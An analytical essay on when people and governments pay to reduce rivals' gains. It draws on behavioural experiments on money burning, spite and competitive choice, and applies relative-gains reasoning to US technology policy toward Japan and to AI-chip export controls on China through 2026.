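Real companies often set targets for market share. J. Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy studied the consequences in *Competitor Orientation* (1996). In their laboratory exercises on pricing, more than 40% of participants were willing to sacrifice some of their company's profit to beat or harm a competitor. Armstrong and Collopy also looked at 20 large American companies whose goals an earlier researcher had recorded. Companies that aimed at market share were later less profitable, and less likely to survive, than those that aimed at profit. Armstrong and Kesten Green reviewed a dozen newer studies in *Competitor-Oriented Objectives* (2007) and again concluded that such goals are harmful.

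The record of 20 companies can't show that the goals caused the failures. A company that is losing customers has good reason to worry about its market share, so it may have started losing them before it set the goal. The companies were also in different industries, and a goal that was common in a declining industry would look harmful even if it had no effect.

Comparing companies across industries also doesn't show whether an aggressive firm outlasts its direct rivals, which was Schaffer's question. A firm that produces 60 against a rival's 40 earns 1,200, less than the 1,600 that firms earn in more peaceful markets, but its rival earns only 800. So pursuing market share could lower a company's profit, as Armstrong and Collopy claim, and still drive its competitors out of business.

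Other studies seemed to support pursuing market share. In *Market Share* (1975), Robert Buzzell, Bradley Gale and Ralph Sultan reported that businesses with larger shares earned higher returns on investment. But a good product or a capable manager will raise both share and returns. Robert Jacobson and David Aaker, in *Is Market Share All That It's Cracked Up to Be?* (1985), allowed for such common causes and found that share had a much smaller effect on returns. Even if a larger share is profitable, a firm may lose more by cutting prices to win it than it gains.

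A share target can also have different motives. A manager may simply enjoy being number one, an intrinsic concern for standing. The owners may expect a larger company to have lower costs, or they may hope that a reputation for aggression will make competitors back off, as in Vickers's argument. If that argument is right, a rival will cut its output after learning of the target. Researchers could test this by finding companies that changed how they paid their managers for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects, such as a change in tax law, and checking whether their direct competitors produced less afterwards.

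## Experiments with people: who pays to reduce another's income

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a manager pursues market share for profit or for the pleasure of being number one. Experimenters can separate such motives more easily because they decide how much money each person starts with, what it costs to reduce someone else's income, and whether the victim can retaliate.

Many of them use a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). For two people, it is

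U = x − a(y − x) when the person is behind

U = x − b(x − y) when the person is ahead

Here a is how much she dislikes each unit by which she trails, and b is how much she dislikes each unit by which she leads. The first line is Grieco's utility function with a in place of k, so when she is behind

r = a/(1 + a)

Multiplying out the second line gives (1 − b)x + b·y, so when she is ahead

r = −b/(1 − b)

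which is negative whenever b is positive. The average weights that Fehr and Charness report correspond to an a of 0.533 and a b of 0.326.

In these terms, an envious person has a b of zero, a fair-minded person has a positive b, and someone who wants to dominate has a negative b, because she enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed that people with a negative b exist but left them out because they would hardly change the outcome of the games the theory was meant to explain. To find them, we have to look at what people do when they are level or ahead.

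### Burning money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Zizzo and Oswald put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. The players first built up money by gambling. The two whose surnames came first in the alphabet got larger stakes and then a gift, and everyone knew it. These two had about £11 on average, and the others about £6. Each player could then pay to destroy, or "burn", the others' money. The price was 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound burned, depending on the session. Players decided once, anonymously, and nobody could make money by burning.

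Even so, 62.5% of the players burned something, and the average player lost almost half her earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to deter nearly everyone. At that price, the average amount burned fell to about 525 units of the experiment's currency, from about 940 at the three lower prices, but the share of players who burned was unrelated to the price.

This is hard to reconcile with the Fehr–Schmidt formula. In a group of four, the formula divides a equally among the three rivals, so the poorest player gains a/3 from each unit she burns. Each unit she spends costs her 1 + a, because it also leaves her further behind all three. She should therefore burn only if the price, p, satisfies

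p < a/(3(1 + a))

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a measures how much a person dislikes having less than others. When destroying £1 of another player's money costs 2 pence, an a of 0.07 is enough to make the burner do it. At 25 pence, she needs an a above 3, and Fehr and Schmidt estimated that only about one person in ten has an a that high. Most of the burners should therefore have stopped at 25 pence, but they didn't.

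Players who were ahead also paid to burn others' money. Zizzo and Oswald found almost no correlation between a player's wealth and how much she burned. But most of the richer burners didn't target the poor. In 71% of cases, they burned the wealthiest of the other three at least as much as the second wealthiest, and the second at least as much as the third. Only about 15% of the burners who had received the gift burned the two poorer players at least as much as the other recipient.

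Even those few may not have wanted a bigger lead. One player who had received the gift and won the most explained afterwards, "I knew I was going to be fried by the other players", and said he had therefore fried them first. Players who expected to be burned so much that they finished below zero could also burn others for free, because the experimenters raised negative balances to zero. About a quarter of the players finished below zero, but this rule probably made little difference, because burners were no more likely than others to be among them.

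In later experiments, Zizzo removed the reason to strike first by carrying out the decisions of only one randomly chosen player. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of this research, reports that people then burned less and gave more attention to the price, but still tended to narrow the gaps between players. Across the three experiments in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000), about 80% of those who burned or redistributed money took at least as much from richer players as from poorer ones.

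### The joy of destruction

Envy can't explain why someone would harm a person who has the same amount as they do. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements. The students were in fixed, anonymous pairs with equal expected pay, and after each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's money. Destroying it cost them nothing, so even a tiny positive r would be a reason to do it.

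When victims could see what their partners had done, students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. The rate rose to 39.4% in another version, where a random draw also destroyed some of everyone's money, so a student could pass off her own act as bad luck. Students who had reason to expect that their partner had earned more than they had were not significantly more destructive, which is evidence against envy as the motive.

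Abbink and Sadrieh called this game the joy of destruction, but they acknowledged that some students may have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do the same. Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann later ran a one-round version in which destroying five units cost one, so r had to be above 0.2 for destruction to be worthwhile. Jeon and Mago report that 25.8% of participants destroyed money when they could hide it and 10% when they couldn't. Of those who destroyed money when they could hide it, 56.3% expected their partners to do so too.

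Fear of being attacked seems to be a major reason people destroy others' earnings. In Abbink and Thomas de Haan's first-strike game, players who were building up earnings could pay to wipe out their partner's earnings and disable the partner. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players could do this and zero when only one could. Dora Simunovic and colleagues found a similar drop in a simpler game, from about half of participants to 4%. Other experiments with only one possible attacker have found more destruction, 15.5% in one and 11% in another, though destruction was free in the second.

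People in these games usually start with equal amounts, so destroying another player's money puts them ahead. Neither an envious person nor a fair-minded one would pay for that, but between none and about 15% of participants do, including 8% in Watson and colleagues' online game. Some of them may have been bored. When Julia Müller and colleagues gave participants something else to do alongside the game, they destroyed significantly less of others' money.

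The largest review doesn't settle whether people who are ahead behave differently. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. On average, people took about 30% of their opportunities to destroy money, but these studies include feuds, contests and games with retaliation. People whom luck had put ahead destroyed money less often than people in equal pairs, as a fairness theory would predict. This effect disappeared when Karakostas and colleagues looked only at money-burning and joy-of-destruction games and allowed for other differences between the studies.

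### Choosing a lead over a larger payoff

Another group of experiments never mentions destruction. People choose between a larger payoff for themselves and a smaller one that leaves them further ahead, or less far behind. The choices look alike, but they differ in how high r must be and in where the chooser stands:

| Choice (own payoff / other's payoff) | Larger payoff | Better relative position | Chooser's position | r must exceed |
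|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing difference game, if the partner cooperates | 6 / 6 | 5 / 0 | level, then ahead | 0.17 |
| Solnick and Hemenway's incomes, in thousands of dollars | 100 / 200 | 50 / 25 | behind, then ahead | 0.29 |
| Triple Dominance Measure | 540 / 280 | 480 / 80 | ahead in both | 0.30 |
| Sharing Game | 7 / 9 | 5 / 3 | behind, then ahead | 0.33 |
| Slider Measure, one item | 100 / 50 | 85 / 15 | ahead in both | 0.43 |

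Psychologists have used the maximizing difference game since the 1960s. Two players each get 6 if both cooperate. If only one competes, she gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing, and if both compete, both get nothing. Since nobody can earn more by competing, a player who competes seems to want to beat her partner.

A player who competes may only be afraid of losing to her partner. If he competes, she gets nothing whatever she does, but by competing too she can stop him from getting 5. A player with the average Fehr–Schmidt weights would dislike being ahead. By cooperating rather than competing, she gains 2.63 if her partner cooperates and loses 2.67 if he competes. She will therefore compete if she thinks he is less than about 50% likely to cooperate.

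Psychologists use decomposed games, in which a person chooses among fixed payoffs for herself and a stranger, so she doesn't have to guess what the stranger will do. They use these choices to measure social value orientation, the weight people give to their own and others' outcomes. One such test, the Triple Dominance Measure, has nine questions with three options each. The first question offers 480 points for each person, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. Someone who picks the third option over the second gives up 60 points to reduce the stranger's payoff by 200, even though she would have come out ahead either way. A person counts as competitive if she makes this kind of choice on at least six of the nine questions.

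*Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 8,021 participants in 31 countries and regions, and found that 13.7% were competitive by that measure. Pletzer (2018) puts the share in the population at about 12%. But the newer Slider Measure, in which people choose from nine points along a scale, classed only 2.7% of the same participants as competitive. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the many slider items that have no separate competitive option. For example, when the choices run from 50 for oneself and 100 for the other to 85 for oneself and 15 for the other, selfish and competitive people both choose the last option.

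The two measures may also differ partly because widening a lead costs more, per unit taken from the other person, on the slider. Only one slider item makes people pay to widen a lead, and they must give up 15 to take 35 from the other person. Someone with an r of 0.35 would refuse that trade but accept the trade of 60 for 200, so she would be merely selfish on the slider but competitive on the other measure.

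These choices come close to testing for dominance, because the chooser is ahead, nobody has provoked her and the stranger can't retaliate. One weakness is that the choices usually involve points rather than money. Researchers have since given the same choices to language models. Liu and colleagues also found that competitive people trusted strangers less and expected fewer of them to return a lost wallet, so they may see more of life as a contest.

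In *The Sharing Game*, Kennelly and Fantino (2007) gave 200 students 20 choices, such as 7 for themselves and 9 for another player, or 5 for themselves and 3 for the other. Playing for real money affected what students chose. Always taking the larger payoff would have earned a paid student $10.08 and the other player $13.44, while always taking the smaller one would have earned them $6.72 and $3.36. Alternating between the two, which was the most common strategy overall, would have given each player $8.40.

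Students who played for money took the larger payoff 59% of the time, compared with 39% for those who played only for points. A cluster of students playing for points took the smaller payoff every time, but there was no such cluster among those playing for money. Whether students thought the other player was a person or a computer made no difference. A computer has no use for money, so the competitive students were presumably trying to win rather than to make the other player suffer.

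Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health for *Is More Always Better?* (1998). In one question, they asked people to choose between a world where they earned $50,000 and others earned $25,000, and a world where they earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% preferred the first world, where they earned less but were ahead of others.

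People often cite this result as proof that nearly half of us would give up half our income to be on top. But the richer world also puts the respondent far behind. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the poorer world is worth 50 − 25b and the richer one 100 − 100a, so a person chooses the poorer world when

a > 0.5 + b/4

Someone with an a of 0.7 and a b of 0.3 would choose to earn $50,000 while others earn $25,000, even though she dislikes being ahead. Solnick and Hemenway could have separated the motives by adding a world in which everyone earned $75,000. A fair-minded person would prefer that world to the $50,000 one, and so would anyone with an r below one half. The respondents were also only answering a survey question, so they gave up no money.

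Respondents cared about their position much more in some areas than in others. Physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least, according to the blog post *Mea Culpa*. This suggests that people care about position partly because it helps them get other things. Good looks help a person compete for partners and jobs, while a week of vacation is just as restful if the neighbours get two. In a more recent survey by Solnick, which the University of Vermont summed up as "Just ahead of the Joneses", Americans wanted to be slightly better off than their neighbours, which is closer to a concern with rank than to a wish for the largest possible lead.

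### Price, secrecy and unearned money

People destroy others' money less often when they have to pay to do it. Karakostas and colleagues found this in the 51 studies of money burning and joy of destruction, though having to pay didn't significantly affect the proportion of money destroyed. They could only compare free destruction with costly destruction, because prices varied too much between experiments for a finer comparison.

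A linear r also implies that people should be more willing to harm someone when the same sacrifice does more damage. *A behavioral measure for spite* (Romanowich, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking participants to choose between hypothetical rewards for themselves and losses for people they disliked. In the first experiment, more than half made at least one spiteful choice, but they were no more likely to do so when the other person would lose more. In the second, which had older participants, spiteful choices became more common overall as the loss grew, though the differences between particular amounts were not significant. Together with the burners who ignored the price, these results suggest that many people first decide whether to hurt someone and give less thought to how much damage they do relative to what they give up.

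The experiment measures something different from money burning, because a disliked person may have done something to deserve the dislike. Spiteful choices generally became rarer as the target became more socially distant, so people mostly directed their spite at particular enemies. A rival in business or politics may be more like such an enemy than like an anonymous stranger. But the design can't show whether participants cared about being ahead of the people they harmed.

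Across all 95 studies, participants destroyed money about 15 percentage points less often when others could observe them, although the estimate is imprecise. Observation by the victim alone had no clear effect. Destruction is not always most common under complete secrecy. In Tobias Vorlaufer's joy-of-destruction game with 480 people in rural Namibia, as reported by Jeon and Mago, 15.8% of participants destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter their decision in person. The share was 29.8% when they were anonymous to the other participants but not to the experimenter, and 19.4% when they were anonymous to both.

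People destroy more of a rival's money when the rival's advantage is unearned, even when the gap in money is the same. In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, players without gifts burned about one extra unit for each unit a rival had received as a gift, and much less for each unit won by gambling. Players with gifts responded more to gambling winnings. Karakostas and colleagues found that a fair procedure for handing out money reduced the frequency of destruction by about 9 percentage points in the games designed to study it. Paweł Niszczota and Cornelia Grützner found that people would pay to reduce the earnings of others who had used a language model to do a task. According to Jeon and Mago, the motive was resentment of the shortcut rather than envy of the money.

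None of these reactions fits neatly into a formula based on x and y alone. A person who burns another's gift but spares the same amount of winnings has two values of r for the same gap. *Antisocial behavior in experiments* (Sanjaya, 2023) reviewed 46 studies and named reducing inequality and pure spite as the main motives. Resentment of how somebody got ahead should be counted alongside them.

Hardship may also make people care more about getting ahead of rivals. Sebastian Prediger and colleagues compared herders in two areas of southern Namibia that had similar cultures but different amounts of usable pasture. Where pasture was poor, 40% of participants paid to destroy a stranger's money, compared with 23% where it was better. Among those who didn't expect the stranger to destroy their money, the figures were 22% and 7%, so fear doesn't explain the whole difference. Herders who compete for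 scarce grass have a practical reason to worry about a neighbour's wealth, and they may carry that worry into a game where they gain nothing by reducing someone else's money.

### From rival groups to rival countries

People often harm outsiders more readily than members of their own group, but only when the group means something to them, as political and ethnic groups do. When Simunovic and colleagues assigned people to groups arbitrarily, group membership had no significant effect on whom they attacked. In an experiment with more than 400 Americans, Subhasish Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago found that both Republicans and Democrats destroyed more when they learned the other person's party. Democrats reacted to party whether or not they knew the other person's income, but Republicans did so only when they didn't know it.

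Acting as part of a group also makes people more destructive. *Antisocial Behavior in Groups*, by Bauer and colleagues, reports an experiment with 2,309 people in Slovakia and Uganda. Those who decided in groups, with randomly assigned peers, were more likely to make choices that left everyone poorer but improved their own group's relative position. In later work by the same team, with more than 10,000 people, the rate of destruction rose from roughly 4% to 13% when individuals could not be held responsible for what their group did. Voters who support a policy that hurts another country are in a similar position, because nobody can trace the harm to any one of them.

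Around 1990, Robert Reich, who later became US labour secretary, asked a series of American audiences to choose between a decade in which the American economy grew by 25% and Japan's by 75%, and one in which both grew by only about 10%. Most people in every group except the economists preferred the slower growth. A person who chooses it gives up some 15 points of American growth to prevent some 65 points of Japanese growth, so if she cares about growth rates, she needs an r of only about a quarter.

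Whether those Americans were ahead depends on the measure. Japan's economy was a little over half the size of America's and would have stayed smaller even after growing 75%, so by total size the Americans were giving up growth to protect a lead. But Japan was already about as rich per person, and by that measure they were trying not to fall behind. Reich's question was also informal, and his audiences could imagine how a much richer Japan might affect American jobs or security, so they may have cared about Japan's growth only because of those effects.

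David Rousseau's *Motivations for Choice* (2002) used controlled experiments to study when relative gains become salient to people, rather than whether people care about absolute or relative gains. He examined both the situation and the beliefs people bring to it. This approach fits the laboratory evidence better than a single national r would, because the same person may destroy money a stranger was given, spare money the stranger won, and help a friend.

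For *The Impact of In-Group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim ran a survey experiment with a sample of the general American population, varying whether a trade policy helped or hurt Americans and whether it helped or hurt people in the partner country. Respondents cared more about Americans than about foreigners, which is ordinary favouritism and could coexist with a negative r. But those who saw trade as a contest between countries tended to prefer a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both.

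Neither envy nor fairness easily explains that preference. Suppose one deal creates 1,000 jobs in each country, and another creates 1,000 in the United States and destroys 1,000 abroad. The first deal leaves neither country behind, so an envious person has no reason to prefer the second, and a fair-minded person would reject the second. Only someone who likes being ahead would choose it. But that choice gives up no American jobs, so she would make it whether her r was 0.01 or 0.9.

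Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun replied in *Fair Share?* (2021) that much of what looks like a desire for relative gains is concern for fair shares. They distinguished equality, where both countries gain the same amount, from equity, where each gains in proportion to what it puts in. An American who believes her country has made most of the concessions may demand most of the benefits without wanting to dominate anyone. If she applied the principle consistently, she would object just as much to her own country taking more than its concessions justified.

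A researcher could separate these motives by holding the American gain and both sides' concessions fixed while repeatedly cutting the partner's gain. An envious person's support would stop rising once the two countries gained equally, and a fair-minded person's would begin to fall once the partner got less than its due. Someone who wanted dominance would keep favoring further cuts. The researcher could then make each cut to the partner's gain also eliminate some American jobs, to find out how many jobs that person would give up for a bigger lead.

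## United States technology policy toward Japan and China

In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno compared the American government's responses to Japanese industrial policy in aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. He studied what the government did, whereas Reich had asked audiences to imagine giving up growth to hold Japan back.

In 1988, the United States and Japan agreed to jointly develop a new Japanese fighter, the FSX, based on the American F-16. The next year, members of Congress and Commerce Department officials objected that the project would teach Japanese firms how to build airliners. The first Bush administration reopened the agreement, secured about 40% of the production work for American firms and restricted Japan's access to flight-control software. It also threatened trade sanctions because Japan reserved government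 satellite contracts for its own makers, and in 1990 Japan opened many of those contracts to foreign bidders. But the administration refused when American electronics companies asked for more than $1 billion in federal aid to catch up with Japan in television.

Mastanduno found concern about Japan's relative gains in all three industries. He argued that whether this concern shaped policy depended on which institutions made the decision and on the free-market beliefs of senior officials, who were willing to negotiate over trade barriers but not to subsidise an industry.

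The cost of each policy to the United States explains the pattern about as well. Opening Japan's satellite market raised American sales while holding back a Japanese industry, and the revised fighter deal brought American firms more work. Only television would have required Washington to spend much money, and Washington did nothing there. Under the rule c < r·d, a government with an r barely above zero could have made the same three choices. Controls on chips sold to China are a better test, because American companies may lose sales when the controls work.

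### From a limited lead to the largest possible one

Most advanced AI systems run on specialised chips, and the leading designer is Nvidia, an American company whose chips TSMC makes in Taiwan. For years the United States had followed a "sliding scale" in such technologies, aiming only to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the Biden administration was dropping that policy and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He added that export controls had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, which showed that such controls could also "impose costs on adversaries".

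Taken literally, that goal implies an r of 1, whereas under the sliding scale r falls to zero once the lead reaches two generations. But Sullivan applied the goal only to certain "foundational" technologies, which he linked to military power.

Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the tools to make advanced chips. Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell outside the rules. In October 2023, BIS extended the rules to cover those chips. It also widened the controls on tools, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Since then, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence even for their offices abroad, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced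 Computing Items* (2026).

In January 2025, the departing Biden administration extended license requirements for chip exports to much of the world. The Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule, and then began to relax the controls on China too. In August 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell China some weaker chips in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump offered to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, in return for 25%.

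The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that offer into a rule in January. The bureau would judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. Sellers had to certify that the exports would not delay any American customer's order, and that China would receive at most half as many of each chip as American customers did. The second condition is close to a formula for relative gains, because it limits China to one chip for every two that Americans get. But it applies to each product separately and ignores the chips that China makes itself, so it doesn't fix the ratio of the two countries' computing power.

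Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips remained off limits, so the January rule brought back something like the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned.

### The rules in late 2026

By May 2026, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to sell, according to records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). About 31% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Defense Department lists as Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added to the list only after receiving their licences.

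The United States tightened its policy again in November. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, and a new rule requires licences for chips going to centres that could supply them with large amounts of it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the rule limits Chinese companies to 12 million units of processing performance per data centre or linked group of centres, unless BIS approves more. An H200 chip scores about 15,800 on that measure, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, far too few to train a leading AI model. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except to American companies' own data centres there.

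Nvidia announced a day later that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, one of which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

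### What American companies lose

In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China, about 2% of its total revenue. That total was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

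Earlier losses took up a larger part of a smaller business. When the government began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip designed for China, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it no longer needed. Its results for the quarter ended April 2025 also show $2.5 billion in H20 sales that it couldn't ship, and it expected to lose another $8 billion in the following quarter. China, including Hong Kong, provided 26% of its revenue in the year before the first controls. The figure is now about 9.5%, but 9.5% of the latest quarter is $11 billion, more than Nvidia earned from China in that entire year. (Most of the $11 billion came from products other than the licensed chips.)

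Toolmakers depend more on China. In October 2022, the American company Lam Research expected the new rules to reduce its sales the next year by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese chipmakers then bought so much of the older equipment they could still buy legally that China's share of Lam's revenue rose from 31% in its 2022 financial year to 42% in its 2024 financial year.

The broadest estimate comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a New York Fed study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues. When the government put Chinese companies on its control lists, their American suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a total loss of about $130 billion in market value. The suppliers' profits and employment also fell, and Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. The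 study covers more than the 2022 chip rules, and share prices reflect the losses investors expect, which may be wrong.

Critics of the controls argue that lost sales also weaken the American lead, because revenue pays for research. This argument is weak for Nvidia at present. In the latest quarter, the company spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, including research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, so it could cover $2.4 billion in lost sales many times over without cutting research. The argument is stronger for toolmakers, which can lose a large fraction of their customers at once.

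### What China loses

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China 15%. Their data covered only a small part of the world total, and Chinese companies have reason to hide what they own.

China's main substitute is Huawei's Ascend line. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved would outnumber the 910Cs in that plan, and each H200 is faster than a 910C. Huawei can't make more partly because tool controls keep its suppliers from buying the most advanced machines.

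Smuggling reduces China's loss by an unknown amount. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. Renting chips abroad was legal for much of this period, and nobody has a reliable count of rented chips either.

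Even the number of H200s that reached China is unclear. At about $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000. But AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, which would be worth $18 billion at that price. These figures are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those sales.

Senators cited estimates in November that China's best AI systems trail America's by six to nine months. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), the House Intelligence and Foreign Affairs chairmen credit the controls with strengthening the American advantage. They spoke after a classified briefing, so outsiders can't check their evidence. We can't tell from the current gap how large it would have been without the controls, and American companies were already ahead before 2022.

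### Comparing the losses

Suppose the United States blocks $100 of chip sales. About 75% of Nvidia's revenue is left after the cost of making its products, so if nobody else buys the chips, the American side loses about $75. China still has its $100. It loses only the difference between what the chips would have been worth to it and what it can get by spending the money on something else. The r at which blocking the sale becomes worthwhile is the American loss divided by the Chinese one:

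| China's loss per $100 of blocked sales | r needed if no other customer buys the chips | r needed if other customers buy half of them |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 3 | 1.5 |
| $100 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| $300 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

If other customers buy all the chips at the same price, any r above zero is enough. Nvidia may be close to that position, since it has been growing fast without much revenue from China. The suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied seem closer to the middle column. China's loss is even less certain. A Chinese laboratory that can rent the same chips in Malaysia loses little, while one that must cancel a large training run may lose many times the price of the chips.

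The numbers therefore don't show whether the United States loses more from the controls than it takes away from China, but the controls look much better when measured in computing power than in money. Blocking a sale takes no computing power from Americans, and may free some for them, so a government that cared only about its share of the world's computing power would block every sale. A government that cared about money would need to know which row of the table matched its situation before deciding.

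### Selling some of the lead

With the 25% charge, the United States gives up part of its lead in exchange for revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the arrangement routed the chips from Taiwan through the United States. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the charge as a tariff on the sales. On $2.4 billion in sales, the charge comes to about $600 million, less than the federal government spends in an hour.

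Unless the tariff makes Chinese buyers pay more, it only moves money from Nvidia to the Treasury, and the country as a whole gains nothing extra. The side payment in Powell's example made a deal safe by narrowing the gap in strength, but China's military could use an H200 just as well after Nvidia had paid the tariff. If officials believed that the chips were a serious danger, it would be strange for them to allow the sales in return for $600 million a quarter.

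US officials may have believed that selling chips to China would protect America's lead. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for years that America should not concede the Chinese market, and called doing so "a disservice to our country". If Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei has fewer customers and less money to improve its own. On this view, a sale brings both an absolute and a relative gain, so Washington doesn't have to choose between them.

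Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, takes the opposite view. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026), he said that if Nvidia could sell its chips freely to China, the Chinese Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". The two men disagree about whether Chinese buyers gain more from the chips than China's own chip industry loses from their sale.

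### Beijing's countermeasures

China's response to the H200 chip counts against Huang's argument. When the United States finally allowed sales, the Chinese government restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Chinese companies were short of computing power, so China gave up an absolute gain even though it was behind the United States.

China's refusal of the H20 chip makes more sense as a response to a broken commitment than as spite. Washington allowed sales of the H20, blocked them and allowed them again within four months of 2025. A company that rebuilds its systems around American chips gives Washington the power to hurt it later, and no American president can bind the next one. Critics can reasonably argue that the export controls created this distrust, but China set up its first large state fund for chipmaking in 2014 and would have pursued self-reliance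 without the controls, though perhaps more slowly. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, sooner than many American officials had expected. Huawei's designers had begun work on such chips long before the controls, which then gave them a large home market with little foreign competition.

China has also imposed costs on the United States. In 2023, it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron, and began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024, it banned exports of both metals to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete export ban could reduce American output by $3.4 billion. China's sales of the metals to the United States were worth a small fraction of that, so even a very low r would have justified the ban.

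But Beijing suspended the ban for a year in November 2025, as part of a truce in which Washington suspended some of its own controls. This suggests that each side restricts trade partly to have something to give back, a motive distinct from security and from pleasure in another's loss. The United States likewise halted sales of jet-engine technology for Chinese airliners during a dispute over rare earths in 2025, and resumed them a few weeks later. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) also notes that Trump has imposed or threatened technology restrictions before other high-level meetings with China. A bargaining motive is instrumental, but if Washington has one, we should expect it to lift controls in exchange for concessions that do nothing for its security.

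### Security or dominance

American officials freely use the language of dominance, but their slogans are poor evidence of what they want. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* has the word in its title, yet Mast argues in it that adversaries use American technology to strengthen their armed forces. That is Powell's instrumental motive, and a government with that motive might also want the largest possible lead if it believed that AI could decide a war.

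The choice of targets is better evidence of American motives. The November rule allows exemptions for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, because the Commerce Department thinks they pose less of a threat. A government that objected to any Chinese gain would have no reason to help Alibaba increase its sales. The United States also depends on TSMC in Taiwan and on ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it has not tried to push either behind American firms. Because Japan is an ally, fear of attack can't explain how the United States treated it, but fear for American industries can.

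The changes since 2025 fit neither motive well, because the military danger from China did not fall when Trump offered the H200 in December 2025 and rise again eleven months later. But in November 2026 Huang resigned after reports of an affair with a woman who worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Huang had been a key driver of the argument for selling, and that the revelations had put that argument in question.

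The officials in charge also disagree with one another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but Commerce, which had the power to do it, had not. Commerce even announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that Mast's congressional committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let lawmakers block chip exports, against the wishes of some of the president's allies. Mastanduno's explanation of the Japanese cases also applies here. People with different values of r are competing to set the policy, and the result depends partly on who is winning.

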